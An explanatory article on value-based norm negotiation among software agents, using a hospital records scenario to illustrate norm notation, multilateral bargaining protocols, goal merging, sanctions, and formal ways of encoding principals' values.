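# Value-based negotiation of norms between agents

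## Norms, values and bargaining in a system of many agents

In value-based norm negotiation, software agents agree on the rules that will govern them. Each agent is a program that acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. The rules, called norms, state explicitly what one agent owes another, must not do, or has authority to do. Each agent has a formal record of its principal's values, which are lasting concerns such as privacy or safety, and it makes and judges proposals by how well they serve those values. The method belongs to computer science research on multi-agent systems, in which many programs with different owners and aims have to work together.

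The running example is a hospital scenario from *Nova*, a framework for this kind of negotiation (Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues, 2021). Three parties must agree on who may read patient records and what physicians may do with them, and each brings one requirement. The hospital administration puts patient safety first and wants physicians to treat patients (R1). Its legal department puts privacy first and wants physicians not to disclose sensitive information without the patient's consent (R2). A government agency puts national security first and wants its officers to have access to patients' information (R3).

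On an ordinary day the hospital can satisfy all three, but some patients bring them into conflict. In an emergency, physicians need to share a patient's history quickly, and R2 slows them down. When a patient is involved in a national security case, officers want the information that R2 requires physicians to keep confidential. Better drafting won't remove these conflicts, because they are trade-offs between things the parties rightly care about. The physicians and patients also have a great deal at stake, but they take no part in the negotiation.

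### Rules that agents can break

*Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) defines a normative multi-agent system as a multi-agent system together with one or more systems of explicit norms. The agents can decide whether to follow the norms, and the normative systems specify how and to what extent the agents can change the norms. An older definition, by Jones and Carmo, already allowed for violations but did not include the agents' control over the norms, without which they would have nothing to negotiate.

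*Norm Negotiation in Multiagent Systems* (Boella and van der Torre, 2006) treats norms as soft constraints, which agents can violate. Ordinary software treats a rule as a hard constraint and makes the forbidden action unavailable. When norms are soft, the system has to watch for violations and respond to them, for instance with a sanction, an unwelcome consequence attached to breaking the norm.

Singh makes the practical case for this in *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, drawing on work on a thirty-year ocean-observation project in which laboratories lend each other instruments and data. The project's software can't control what members do outside the system. A borrower who has an instrument can change its firmware, and someone who reads a dataset can publish it on another website. Similarly, the hospital can lock a file, but it can't stop a physician who has properly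 read the file from talking about it elsewhere.

Sometimes violating a norm is also the right thing to do. In one of Singh's scenarios, a researcher breaks a publication rule to warn the press of a severe algae bloom, and the sanctioning process absolves her because she acted to protect public health. A system that made the breach impossible would have prevented the warning. Bench-Capon and Modgil go further and hold that a system whose agents always comply does not operate through norms at all (cited in Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2019, *Norm emergence in multiagent systems*).

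*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects that this definition cannot be used for large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, because it presupposes agents whose cognitive machinery somebody designed. This seems at odds with the definition's wording, since Boella and colleagues state that they presume nothing about an agent's internal workings. But the objection does fit the field's practice, because experimenters have usually built the agents themselves and so knew that the agents could represent a norm and weigh whether to obey it. A researcher would have to find out whether a language model can do this.

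### The five parts of a norm

Aydoğan and colleagues write a norm as t(subject, object, condition, content), where t is the type of norm and can be c for a commitment, p for a prohibition or a for an authorisation. The subject is the agent the norm applies to, and the object is the agent towards whom it holds. The condition brings the norm into force, and the content is the thing to do or refrain from doing. They adapt the form from Singh, whose version also includes the organisation within which the norm holds and two further types, sanctions and powers.

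A norm in this sense is a directed legal relation between two parties. It does not depend on custom, so gossiping about patients does not become a norm just because every physician in the building does it.

A norm normally starts as conditional, meaning that nobody owes anything under it yet. Once its condition comes true, the norm becomes "detached" (in force) and then ends as either satisfied or violated. If the condition can no longer come true, the norm expires.

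For R1 the administration would like this commitment:

`c(physician, hospital_administration, true, treat)`

The condition is "true", so the norm skips the conditional stage and is in force from the start. The physician satisfies the commitment by treating the patient. A physician who fails to do so violates it and answers to the administration. Other commitments take effect only when their condition is met. Under `c(staff, hospital_administration, shared_computer, logout)`, a member of staff who uses a shared computer is then committed to the hospital administration to log out.

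For R2 the legal department would like a prohibition:

`p(physician, hospital_administration, true, disclose_information)`

This norm, too, is in force from the start. Disclosure violates it, and it counts as satisfied if disclosure never happens. The physician again answers to the administration, although the legal department wanted the rule, and a patient whose secret is disclosed has no claim under the norm. The formula forbids all disclosure, so it is stricter than the requirement behind it, R2, which allows disclosure with consent. Replacing "true" with "¬consent" (¬ means "not") would make the norm match R2. Much of the bargaining over norms consists of small edits like this one.

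For R3 the agency would like an authorisation:

`a(government_officer, hospital_administration, case, access_patient_information)`

Here the norm does start as conditional, because an officer must first present a case for needing the information. If there is a deadline and the officer misses it, the norm expires. Once the officer presents the case, the norm is in force, and it is satisfied when the officer reads the records. If the hospital never lets the officer in, it violates the authorisation, and the administration is accountable to the officer.

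That reversal separates an authorisation from a permission. A permission lifts a ban, and nobody can violate it. An officer who may read a file but finds the archive locked has no complaint. Singh's (2025) course slides, *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*, explain the underlying distinction between a privilege and a claim, which goes back to the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. A privilege is freedom from another party's claims, while a claim is stronger because it puts the other party under a duty. The agency's authorisation gives its officers a claim, so the hospital has to support them in using it.

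Under the life cycle in *Nova*, an authorisation in force is violated if its content never comes about, so if an officer presents a case but never reads the file, the hospital is technically in breach. An authorisation can also be satisfied before its condition holds, so an officer who reads the file first and presents the case afterwards has satisfied the norm. In Singh's earlier scheme, the same officer has violated it, because acting without the condition violates an authorisation. A hospital using the later version would need a companion prohibition, `p(government_officer, hospital_administration, ¬case, access_patient_information)`, to keep officers from reading files without a case. Anyone comparing systems in this literature should check which meaning of "authorisation" each one uses.

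### Where norms come from

A human designer usually writes the norms before the system starts. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (2020) points out that such norms typically stay fixed for the system's lifetime. Morris-Martin and colleagues note that when circumstances change, somebody has to redesign all the agents, and some institutions cannot halt while that happens. A hospital, for example, cannot. The designer also has to translate every norm into logic by hand. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) aims to avoid this work by letting language models reason about norms in ordinary words.

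A legislator agent can issue norms while the system runs. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (2017) describes work by Morales and colleagues in which designated agents watch the others interact and issue norms to resolve the conflicts they see. This approach copes with change, but it concentrates power. Boella and colleagues report the worry that central control gravely endangers the agents' autonomy, and Morris-Martin and colleagues cite complaints about the resources it requires. In the hospital, a more basic difficulty is that a legislator that sees officers and physicians clash over a file must still decide whether security outranks privacy, which it cannot learn by watching them.

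Norms can also emerge slowly, as agents copy whatever seems to work for their neighbours. Most studies that Morris-Martin and colleagues survey declare a norm established once about 90% of the population follows it. This process suits problems like choosing a side of the road to drive on, where any choice works if everyone makes the same one, but it suits the hospital badly. Isolated groups can keep their own conventions indefinitely. In one simulation, a few planted agents pushing a single rule could replace the prevailing norm while reaching only around 30% of the population. An established norm can also be bad for the people who live under it. The survey gives the example of extortion in places that the Mafia controls. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) reports similar effects in experiments with agents built on language models, where groups developed strong collective biases towards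 one convention even though the individual agents had no preference.

The remaining option is negotiation, in which the agents propose norms to one another until they agree. This respects their autonomy and makes the conflict between their values explicit. Its weakness is that it requires agreement. *MOPaC* (2022) notes that existing protocols for more than two parties require full consensus, which gives every party a veto, and proposes a protocol that lets a subset reach a deal. That would help where the parties left out of the deal can act independently. It is less attractive for norms that bind everybody, because the administration and the agency could then settle the records question without the one party that puts privacy first.

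These sources can be combined. In Singh's ocean project, a teacher who joins as an educator automatically gets access to datasets through norms attached to that role. To use a scientist's instrument, the teacher has to negotiate, and may have to promise not to reboot it.

### How software agents bargain

A textbook negotiation covers a fixed list of issues, each with a range of options, and an outcome picks one option for every issue. If the hospital and the agency disagree only about who may read records (the whole agency or a single officer) and whether access requires a case, there are four possible outcomes. Negotiating over norms allows far more, because an offer can be any set of norms. With twenty candidate norms, there are 2²⁰ possible offers, more than a million.

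An agent compares outcomes by their utility, a number that measures how good each one is for its principal. The simplest utility function gives each issue a weight and each option a score, then adds up the weighted scores. Suppose the agency gives a weight of 0.6 to who may read and 0.4 to the condition. It scores its favourite option on each issue at 1 and the other at 0.5. Unconditional access for the whole agency is then worth 1. Access for the whole agency once there is a case is worth 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, unconditional access for one officer is worth 0.7, and access for one officer once there is a case is worth 0.5. If the agency has to accept less than its favourite outcome, it will therefore accept the condition before it accepts access for only one officer. A concession is a move like this to an offer that is worse for the agent making it and better for another.

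The agents also need rules for taking turns. *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017) extends the standard two-party procedure to any number of parties, and *Nova* uses the result, the stacked alternating offers protocol. The parties take one turn each per round, in a fixed order. The first party makes an offer. The next can accept it, replace it with a counteroffer, or walk away, which ends the negotiation for everyone. Only the latest offer can be accepted, and it becomes the deal once every other party has accepted it in turn. If the administration opens and the legal department counters, for example, the counteroffer becomes the deal when the agency and then the administration accept it. If the deadline arrives before that happens, there is no deal.

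The same researchers tested an alternative in which all parties make offers and then vote on each one. This gives each agent more information about what the others will accept, but requires more communication. In 600 simulated three-party negotiations under each protocol, the simpler stacked version produced higher social welfare, a measure of how well the parties do as a group.

The protocol represents a failed negotiation only as "fail". It doesn't specify the disagreement outcome, which is what the parties are left with when talks fail and the source of much of their bargaining power. The legal department can hold out if the records stay closed when talks break down, and so can the agency if it could get most of what it wants from a court. In the example above, the agency should refuse the deal worth 0.5 if it expects 0.6 from failure, but accept it if it expects 0.3. An agent usually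 doesn't know the others' preferences, so it has to guess how close they are to preferring failure to a deal.

All of this could be bargaining over positions, the demands each side makes, such as letting officers in or keeping them out. In interest-based negotiation, the parties consider the concerns behind those demands. Aydoğan and colleagues credit this approach to Fisher and co-authors and call their own method a variation of it. In a negotiation over consent, privacy favours written consent, which stays on record, while patient safety favours verbal consent, which is quicker to get in an emergency. Two parties who insist on "written" and "verbal" cannot agree. Once each knows the other's concern, they can try verbal consent in emergencies and written consent otherwise, and neither has given up much.

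Not every conflict will disappear this way. Letting an officer read a record helps national security but reduces privacy, and knowing the reasons on both sides doesn't change this. But an agent that knows those reasons can look for a condition or a narrower role that sets one side back only slightly and helps the other a good deal. A table of utilities alone is little help in this search, because it ranks the outcomes without recording why one is better than another.

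## From wishes to an accepted norm: goals, duties and sanctions

The three parties at the hospital need some idea of what the rules should achieve before they can bargain over who reads which records. Boella and van der Torre's model of norm negotiation, the social delegation cycle, follows this order. Agents start with their own desires. From these they negotiate a social goal, a state of affairs that the whole group will work towards. They then negotiate a norm, which turns the goal into duties for individual agents and backs the duties with sanctions or rewards. Finally, each agent decides whether to accept the norm, which it has reason to do only if the norm fulfils one of its original desires.

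Negotiating the goal before the norm roughly separates the benefits of a rule from the burdens it imposes. All three hospital parties might want complete, accurate records but still argue about who has to type them up.

The emphasis on a shared goal comes partly from Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum, who studied how an autonomous agent comes to adopt a norm. In their account, an agent won't treat a rule as a norm if it believes the rule serves only the private interest of whoever issued it. The rule has to aim at the good of the group. Boella and van der Torre thought this left too much informal, including the meaning of "good for the group", so they replaced it with formal limits on what an agent may propose.

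### Merging desires into a goal

Desires in this model are conditional rules. The hospital administration might have the desire "if there is an emergency, share the patient's history", and the legal department "if there is no consent, do not disclose". Each agent also ranks sets of desires, without using numerical utilities, so that it can tell which of two sets would be worse to leave unmet.

The agents take turns making proposals for both the goal and the norm, much as in the stacked alternating offers protocol. But after a rejection, the next agent in line makes the next proposal, even if a different agent objected, and no agent may make the same proposal twice.

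A proposed goal has to come from a merger of the agents' desires. Merging means computing one consistent set of wishes for a group from the separate sets of its members. Logicians usually define it through postulates, which are conditions that any reasonable merging method should meet. Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, explain in words the postulates that Boella and van der Torre adapted to conditional rules:

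- The result respects the integrity constraints, which are the facts and requirements that no wish can override. It contains no contradiction unless the constraints already do.
- If everyone's wishes are compatible with one another and with the constraints, the group adopts all of them.
- Rewording a wish without changing its meaning makes no difference.
- If two subgroups would each choose some of the same options, then together they choose exactly those options.
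- An option that the group chooses from a long list remains its choice when the list gets shorter, as long as the option is still on it.
- When two parties merge their wishes, the result may not give preference to one of them.

The last of these, the fairness postulate, requires that if the result is compatible with one party's wishes, it is also compatible with the other's, assuming that each party's wishes respect the constraints. For example, if the legal department wants a file closed, the agency wants it open, and nothing else is at issue, the merger must leave the question undecided.

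This postulate covers only two parties, and much can go wrong when there are more. Boella and van der Torre give an abstract example with four agents, which can be applied to the hospital. One party wants a shared archive. Another wants to employ temporary staff. A third wants fingerprint logins if there is a shared archive, and a fourth wants no fingerprint logins if there are temporary staff. No two of these wishes clash, but the group can't have all four. It may drop either the first party's wish or the fourth's and keep the other three. Both mergers satisfy every postulate, and the fairness postulate doesn't help choose between them because no two parties conflict directly.

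Konieczny and Pino Pérez have an example in which the choice of method matters even more. Four people own a block of flats and may build a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park, but building two or more of these will raise the rent. Two owners want all three and don't mind the rent. The third wants nothing built and no increase. The fourth wants the tennis court and the car park without an increase, which the constraint makes impossible. To compare the decisions, count how many of the four items (three facilities and the rent) would have to change before each owner was content:

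| Decision | Owner 1 | Owner 2 | Owner 3 | Owner 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build all three, rent rises | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Tennis court only, same rent | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Car park only, same rent | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Build nothing, same rent | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

A majority method picks the outcome with the lowest total, so the owners build everything and the third owner loses on all four items. An arbitration method compares outcomes by the worst-off owner first, then by the next worst-off to break ties. It picks either the tennis court or the car park, which leaves every owner at most two changes from what they want. Both methods satisfy all the postulates, including fairness.

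Boella and van der Torre allow a goal if *some* merging method that meets the postulates would produce it. One agent may therefore propose the majority's outcome and another the arbitrated outcome, so they are partly negotiating whether majorities should win. The social goal is also only one rule from the merged set, so it can be one-sided even when the set is balanced. The model's "fairness" excludes plainly selfish goals but guarantees much less than the word suggests.

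### Gaining by hiding a wish

Merging also relies on agents to report their desires honestly, but they sometimes do better by lying. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2011), in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, illustrate this with three friends planning a holiday. Marie would be happy with a short holiday at home, a short trip to the mountains, or a long trip to both the mountains and the seaside. Alain wants a short trip to the mountains or a long one to the seaside. Pierre wants a short holiday at home or a long one at the seaside.

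If the friends merge these wishes by the majority method, three outcomes tie: the short holiday at home, the short mountain trip and the long seaside holiday. Marie doesn't want the long seaside holiday, so she conceals her wish for the long holiday with both destinations. That wish made the seaside holiday look nearly acceptable to her, because the two are only one change apart. The seaside holiday is two changes away from anything left on her list, so it drops out of the tie. Both remaining outcomes suit her.

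Everaere and colleagues proved that merging methods which measure distance from the parties' wishes do not, in general, prevent a party from gaining by lying about its wishes. A cruder method, which counts only how many parties an outcome satisfies completely, does better. It resembles approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Nobody can gain by lying under this method, at least when the measure of satisfaction also ignores near misses. A party that cares how close the result comes to its wishes may still gain by lying.

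There seems to be a trade-off between sparing the third owner and resisting manipulation. In the block of flats, the cruder method would lead the owners to build everything, since that fully satisfies two of them and no other permitted decision fully satisfies more than one. The arbitration method spares the third owner but is open to manipulation on some measures, even when only two parties merge their wishes and each wants exactly one outcome. Marie needs to know what her friends want before she can pick a lie that helps her, but Everaere and colleagues expect manipulation to be more of a problem with sophisticated software agents than with people, because such agents have more computing power to find a useful lie.

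### Turning the goal into duties

Once the agents have a goal, they negotiate over how to reach it. A proposal at this stage has two parts, a set of duties and a set of sanctions or rewards. Boella and van der Torre write a duty as a rule about what counts as a violation. If nurses must log out of shared computers, and the sanction is a loss of access, the two rules are:

`¬logout → V(n, nurse)`

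`V(n, nurse) → lose_access`

V(n, nurse) means that the nurse has violated norm n. With a reward, not violating the norm leads to something the nurse wants.

This notation expresses less than the five-part norms of *Nova*. It has no object, so the nurse has a duty but doesn't owe it to anyone in particular. It also has no authorisations. Boella and van der Torre leave out permissions and say it isn't clear how the cycle could produce them, so the agency's requirement would have to be written as a duty on the hospital to open its records.

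A proposal must meet four conditions. The norm has to be new. The group must reach its goal if everyone fulfils the new norm and all the existing ones. It must be possible to comply with all the norms at once, so a norm can't oblige a physician to disclose what another norm forbids her to disclose. And each agent must dislike its sanction and want its reward, so a suspension doesn't count as a sanction for a tired nurse who would welcome it.

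Boella and van der Torre's main example has three agents and five tasks. The first agent can do tasks 1, 2 and 3, the second can do 2, 3 and 4, and the third can do 3, 4 and 5. Each wants the tasks it can't do itself to be done. Doing tasks 1, 3 and 5 would give a good result, but doing all five gives the best one. The agents have adopted that as their social goal and now have to divide the work.

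The first agent proposes to do task 1, gives task 2 to the second agent, and leaves tasks 3, 4 and 5 to the third. The second agent accepts. The third, with three of the five tasks, rejects. It is then the second agent's turn, and it proposes to take over task 3 itself:

| Agent | Can do | Rejected proposal | Accepted proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2, 3 |
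| Third | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 5 |

The other two accept, and the group has its norm. Both proposals attach the same sanctions, one for each agent.

Both proposals also meet all the conditions. If each task goes to exactly one agent who can do it, there are twelve ways to divide the work, since two agents can do task 2, three can do task 3 and two can do task 4. Any of the twelve would achieve the goal. The conditions don't favour an even split, and duties have no counterpart to the fairness postulate. The third agent avoided the heavier load only because it could refuse. The first agent has only one task under both proposals, although it could have taken task 2 or 3.

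### Free riders and the acceptance test

An agent accepts a norm if it fulfils a desire that would otherwise go unfulfilled and every other agent would find it best to comply, assuming that all the rest do. To check compliance, the agent works out which decision would leave each of the others with the least bad set of unfulfilled desires. If that decision always complies with the norms, the group is in what Boella and van der Torre call a normative equilibrium.

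Free riders can prevent this. Suppose there are now many agents of each kind, and a task gets done as long as most of the agents responsible for it take part. An agent with a duty to do task 1 strongly wants the tasks it can't do itself to get done, and has a weaker desire not to work. If everybody else does their share, task 1 gets done without it. Its best decision is then to stay idle, because it avoids some work and loses nothing it strongly wants. The others can work this out too, so they reject the norm even though they all want the result.

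A sanction solves the problem. Under the amended proposal, anyone in the group who skips task 1 violates the norm and suffers a sanction. If the agents dislike the sanction more than the work, each one's best decision is now to comply, and the norm passes.

Boella and van der Torre show that some norms need no sanction, using a simpler version of the cycle that draws on Tennenholtz's work on social laws in game theory. There the goal is a payoff that every agent should be able to guarantee itself, and the norm is a restriction on what the agents may do. The norm is "quasi-stable" if no agent can guarantee itself more by breaking it while the others obey.

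Suppose two drivers each get 1 if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 if they crash. Without a rule, neither can be sure of getting more than 0. With the rule "keep right", both can count on 1. A driver who breaks the rule while the other obeys it gets 0, so neither has any reason to break it. Boella and van der Torre call such a norm a convention.

Suppose the hospital and the agency can each share or withhold data. If both share, they get 3 each, and if neither does, they get 1 each. If only one shares, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by withholding, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual sharing to mutual withholding. Without a rule, each can guarantee itself 1 by withholding. The rule "share" raises that guarantee to 3 when both obey it, but a side that breaks it while the other obeys gets 4. The rule is therefore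 quasi-stable only with a sanction that lowers the violator's payoff by at least 1.

But a harsh enough sanction makes compliance the best decision under almost any norm the agents are able to fulfil. The other half of the acceptance test must then exclude bad norms, and it is weak. Boella and van der Torre describe acceptance as a judgement that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, but their formal definition requires only one newly fulfilled desire, so a package that gave the legal department its logout rule and abolished patient consent would pass.

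Boella and van der Torre also assume that violations and sanctions follow directly from what the agents do, which ignores whether anyone detects the violation. A physician who gossips about a patient in the canteen will probably never face a sanction, so she has little reason to fear one. They do say that a norm is only really effective if agents respect it because they accept it, and not just because they fear the sanction.

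### Negotiating how to kill a monster

The original cycle starts from private desires, which other agents can't see. In *Norm negotiation in online multi-player games*, Boella, Caire and van der Torre (2008) adapted it for people and programs that have to tell each other what they want. Their example comes from EverQuest, an online fantasy game whose publisher, Sony, had created a monster called the Sleeper that was meant to be impossible to kill. Close to 200 players from rival groups joined forces and nearly killed it before Sony stepped in to save it, then let them win the next day.

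Boella and colleagues wanted software to support this sort of cooperation. They added an opening step in which players announce their goals and their powers, meaning what they can do. Since hundreds of players would flood the channel, there are shortcuts. When a player announces a personal goal, others can press a "Me too!" button. A player can also announce a goal on everyone's behalf, and it then counts as everyone's unless somebody presses "Not me!". Players describe their goals in ordinary language and give them one of five priorities, from "possible" to "essential", which is much easier than writing logical formulas or stating utilities.

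In the worked example, three negotiators agree on a plan. The first negotiator will throw stones at the Sleeper, which the third wanted. The second will show it a picture, which the first wanted. The third will scare it to death, which the second wanted. To accept the norm, each negotiator has to name one of its announced goals that the norm will achieve, and everyone can check this reason against what the negotiator said at the start.

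A player who has declared a goal can't later claim to want the opposite, but the system doesn't prevent players from lying from the start. Players may also be tempted to hide their powers, because a norm may only give them duties they have the power to fulfil. A player who doesn't announce being able to throw stones, for example, won't have to throw any. The system also records players as agreeing with whatever somebody proposes for everyone unless they press the "Not me!" button, even if they are away at the time.

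Boella and colleagues acknowledge that their rules don't determine a single outcome. In their example, the negotiators could also have agreed on a smaller goal that included only the stones and the scaring, which would have left one of them with nothing to do. Boella and colleagues illustrated the protocol with this invented negotiation and did not test it with players.

### What the cycle leaves open

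The biggest gap is strategy. Boella and van der Torre specify which proposals an agent may make, but not which one it should make or when it should concede. They deliberately left actual procedures for later so that they could capture the basic properties of the cycle. As a result, the most interesting move in the five-task example is unexplained: the second agent offers to do two tasks after it had already accepted a deal in which it did one. It presumably wanted to avoid another rejection, but the negotiation rules don't require an agent to give way or specify by how much.

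An agent can look ahead by backward induction. It starts from the last possible move, works out what the agent making that move would do, and reasons back to the present. Suppose the third agent will make the final proposal, and everyone prefers any division of the tasks to no deal. The third agent can then offer to do task 5, which nobody else can do, and leave the other four tasks to the other agents, who will accept because the alternative is no deal. It should therefore refuse every earlier proposal that gives it more than one task, including the one it accepts in the example, and the order of turns would then determine who does the work.

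This reasoning starts from the last move, so the negotiation must have a limited length. The agents' desires must also be common knowledge, meaning that every agent knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. Otherwise each agent has to keep track of what the first agent thinks the second wants, what the third thinks the first thinks the second wants, and so on. Boella and van der Torre say that how to represent these nested beliefs efficiently is an open problem. Agents that act for competing organisations will rarely have common knowledge of each other's desires. If they do, they also know enough to choose a lie, as Marie did.

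Only the first agent can do task 1 and only the third can do task 5, so neither can pass that task on to anyone else. But either can threaten to withhold its task, which would prevent everyone from getting the best result. In *Negotiating the distribution of obligations with sanctions among autonomous agents*, Boella and van der Torre (2004) found that being the only agent able to do part of a job is a drawback in some cases and an advantage in others. In later work on the fair distribution of collective obligations, they describe a similar trade-off for agents with many abilities, which may get stuck with jobs that few others can do but, under some protocols, also have more proposals to choose from.

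Boella and van der Torre argue that their cycle limits the influence of such powers, because all agents are in the same position while they negotiate the goal, and differences in ability matter only when they divide the duties. This is true, but the agents take on their burdens when they divide the duties. Boella and van der Torre themselves list fairness in both negotiations as an implicit assumption of the model.

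The cycle, like a table of utilities, doesn't record why an agent wants something. The legal department's agent has the rule "if there is no consent, do not disclose", but nothing that connects the rule to privacy. If the agency offers to accept records with the names removed, the department's agent can determine that this is still disclosure without consent, but not that it might protect most of what the department cares about.

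## How an agent's values are written down

The legal department's agent can favor records with the names removed only if it can work out that they protect privacy. It therefore needs a description of what its principal means by privacy and how much privacy matters to the principal compared with safety or security. These meanings and priorities make up the principal's value system. Researchers have encoded value systems in at least five ways, and each loses some distinctions that a principal would care about.

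### Labels and links

The simplest encoding treats a value as a word with a weight. The designer also marks whether each norm promotes the value (+1), demotes it (−1) or has no effect on it (0). *Nova* uses promote and demote links of this kind. An agent can then score a norm by adding the weights of the values the norm promotes and subtracting the weights of those it demotes.

Suppose the legal department gives privacy a weight of 0.6, patient safety 0.3 and national security 0.1. A ban on all disclosure promotes privacy and demotes the other two, so it scores 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. A ban on disclosure without consent promotes and demotes the same values, so it also scores 0.2. The department's agent would therefore trade one norm for the other, even though the difference matters a great deal to the department.

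*Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) points out that AI research has usually specified values as labels such as "fairness", with no formal account of what they mean. Economists have many formulas for income inequality, including the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index, and these can rank the same two societies differently. Two agents that both list "equality" may therefore want different norms without their lists showing the difference.

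### Preferences over states of the world

*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) defines a value by the situations it favours. It describes the world as a set of states and the actions that lead from one state to another. For each value v, an agent has a function Prf_v that takes two states and returns a number from −1 to 1, which measures how much better or worse the second state is than the first according to v. Someone who values equality between men and women would give a positive number to a move from unequal to equal pay.

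A norm changes where actions lead. Without taxes, for example, payday adds a person's whole salary to their money, and under a 20% income tax it adds only 80%. To find out how well a norm n aligns with a value v, the agent takes every path (sequence of steps) that is possible once the norm is in force, and averages the preferences over all the steps:

`Algn(n, v) = [ Σ_p Σ_d Prf_v(before_d, after_d) ] / [ Σ_p length(p) ]`

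Here p runs over the paths, d runs over the steps of each path, and before_d and after_d are the states before and after step d. A positive result means the norm tends to lead towards states that the value favours.

Suppose a patient's record can be sealed, shared with the ward or leaked to the public. For privacy, sharing a sealed record counts as −0.2 and leaking a shared one as −1. For patient safety, sharing counts as +0.8 and leaking makes no difference. If a norm allows sharing, there are four possible paths of two steps:

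| Path | Privacy | Patient safety |
|---|---|---|
| sealed → sealed → sealed | 0 | 0 |
| sealed → sealed → shared | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| sealed → shared → shared | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| sealed → shared → leaked | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| Average over the eight steps | −0.2 | 0.3 |

A ban on sharing leaves only the first path and scores 0 on both values. The agent can now tell how much each norm reduces privacy and increases safety, which it couldn't learn from the labels.

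The formula gives every path the same weight, so the leak gets a quarter of the total. If leaks practically never happen, the privacy score should be close to −0.07, the average over the other three paths. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest weighting the paths by their probabilities when these are known. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) restates the formula with a self-driving car example and gives probabilities, such as 0.6 for a crash when the car drives fast in an unsafe state, but its calculation still treats all paths as equally likely.

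Their example also shows that the formula measures change rather than how good things are. The norm "always drive slowly" keeps the car safe and scores 0 for safety, correctly ranking above "drive fast when safe", which scores about −0.22 because it can lead to an accident. But a norm that left a car permanently in the unsafe state would also score 0, as would one under which safety got much worse and then recovered.

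Sierra and colleagues tested the formula on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 6 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 9 and the other gets 0. They compared three norms: no tax, a tax of one third, and an incremental tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9 but nothing from a gain of 3. They defined the value, equality, in four ways. The strictest definition uses only the gap between the players' total gains, as a share of the larger total, and the loosest uses only the agent's own gain.

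A real system has too many paths to list, so the analysis used a sample of 20,000 paths of ten rounds each. Under the strict definition, the incremental tax ranked first whenever one player always made the same move and the other chose at random. For example, if one player always defects and the other defects half the time, they end with 60 and 15 after ten rounds, a gap of 75%. The one-third tax leaves them with 40 and 10, still a gap of 75%, while the incremental tax leaves them with 35 and 15, a gap of 57%. Under the loosest definition, a player who always cooperated against a random opponent ranked having no tax first and the incremental tax last.

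This encoding lets two agents discover that they mean different things by "equality", but it doesn't stop an agent from calling its own profit "equality". The encoding also shows the danger of scoring a norm on one value alone. The incremental tax cuts the reward for joint cooperation from 6 to 3, the same as for joint defection, and a measure of equality doesn't reflect this loss.

### Judging the action

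Listing the possible states of a hospital would take a long time. A lighter encoding attaches the judgement to actions. For each value, somebody gives every action two numbers between −1 and 1: how praiseworthy it is to do it, and how praiseworthy it is to leave it undone. Negative numbers mean blame, and an action can't earn praise both ways or blame both ways. A norm promotion function then works out how far a norm serves the value:

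- An obligation scores (do − skip) / 2.
- A prohibition scores the same with the sign reversed, (skip − do) / 2.
- A permission scores a fraction of what the obligation would, and the designer picks the fraction.

The second number, which rates not doing the action, distinguishes duties from kindnesses. For patient safety, treating an emergency patient might be rated 1 and not treating her −1, so an obligation to treat scores 1. Phoning a discharged patient to ask how she is might be rated 0.8 and not phoning 0, since nobody blames a physician who doesn't call. An obligation to phone therefore scores only 0.4.

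Each entry pairs an action with its circumstances, so "disclose without consent" and "disclose with consent" are separate entries. If the first gets −0.8 and 0.4 for privacy and the second gets 0 and 0, a ban on the first scores 0.6 and a ban on the second scores 0. The legal department's agent can then tell that banning only disclosure without consent protects as much privacy as banning all disclosure.

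This encoding is simple because it leaves out the consequences of a norm. A norm gets the same score whether everybody or nobody obeys it, and whether or not it carries a sanction. The fraction for permissions is also arbitrary, although it can decide whether a permission beats an obligation. Like the social delegation cycle, this encoding has no authorisations, so the agency would have to ask for a duty to be placed on the hospital instead.

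### From words to measurable properties

Sierra and colleagues say that preferences between states should depend on properties of those states, such as whether men and women earn the same, but don't specify how to derive the preferences from the properties. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, make the properties part of the value by representing it as a taxonomy, with a general concept at the top, more specific concepts below it, and properties that a computer can check at the bottom. Every node can have an importance, for example between −1 and 1, with negative numbers for values that a person opposes.

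Fairness, for example, meant different things to two communities in uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers understood it as balanced give and take, because they didn't want members who asked for help and never offered any. A group of volunteers who support older people rejected this meaning, since the older people mostly ask for help and aren't expected to give it. The volunteers understood fairness as sharing the work evenly among themselves. The taxonomy holds both meanings as separate branches under "fairness", and each community gives zero importance to the branches it doesn't want.

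Osman and d'Inverno measure a community's alignment with its own idea of fairness by multiplying how far it satisfies each property by the property's importance, adding up the results and dividing by the number of properties. Suppose balanced requests have an importance of 1 and a satisfaction of 0.5, and an even workload has an importance of 0.5 and a satisfaction of 0.9. The alignment is (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475. With these weights, a community that fully satisfied both properties would score only 0.75, so the raw scores of two parties whose weights differ aren't comparable.

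For the hospital, "privacy" might branch into consent and anonymity, and anonymity might end in a property such as "the share of disclosed records that identify the patient". An agent with this taxonomy can tell that removing the names satisfies anonymity but not consent, and can point to consent as the branch still in dispute.

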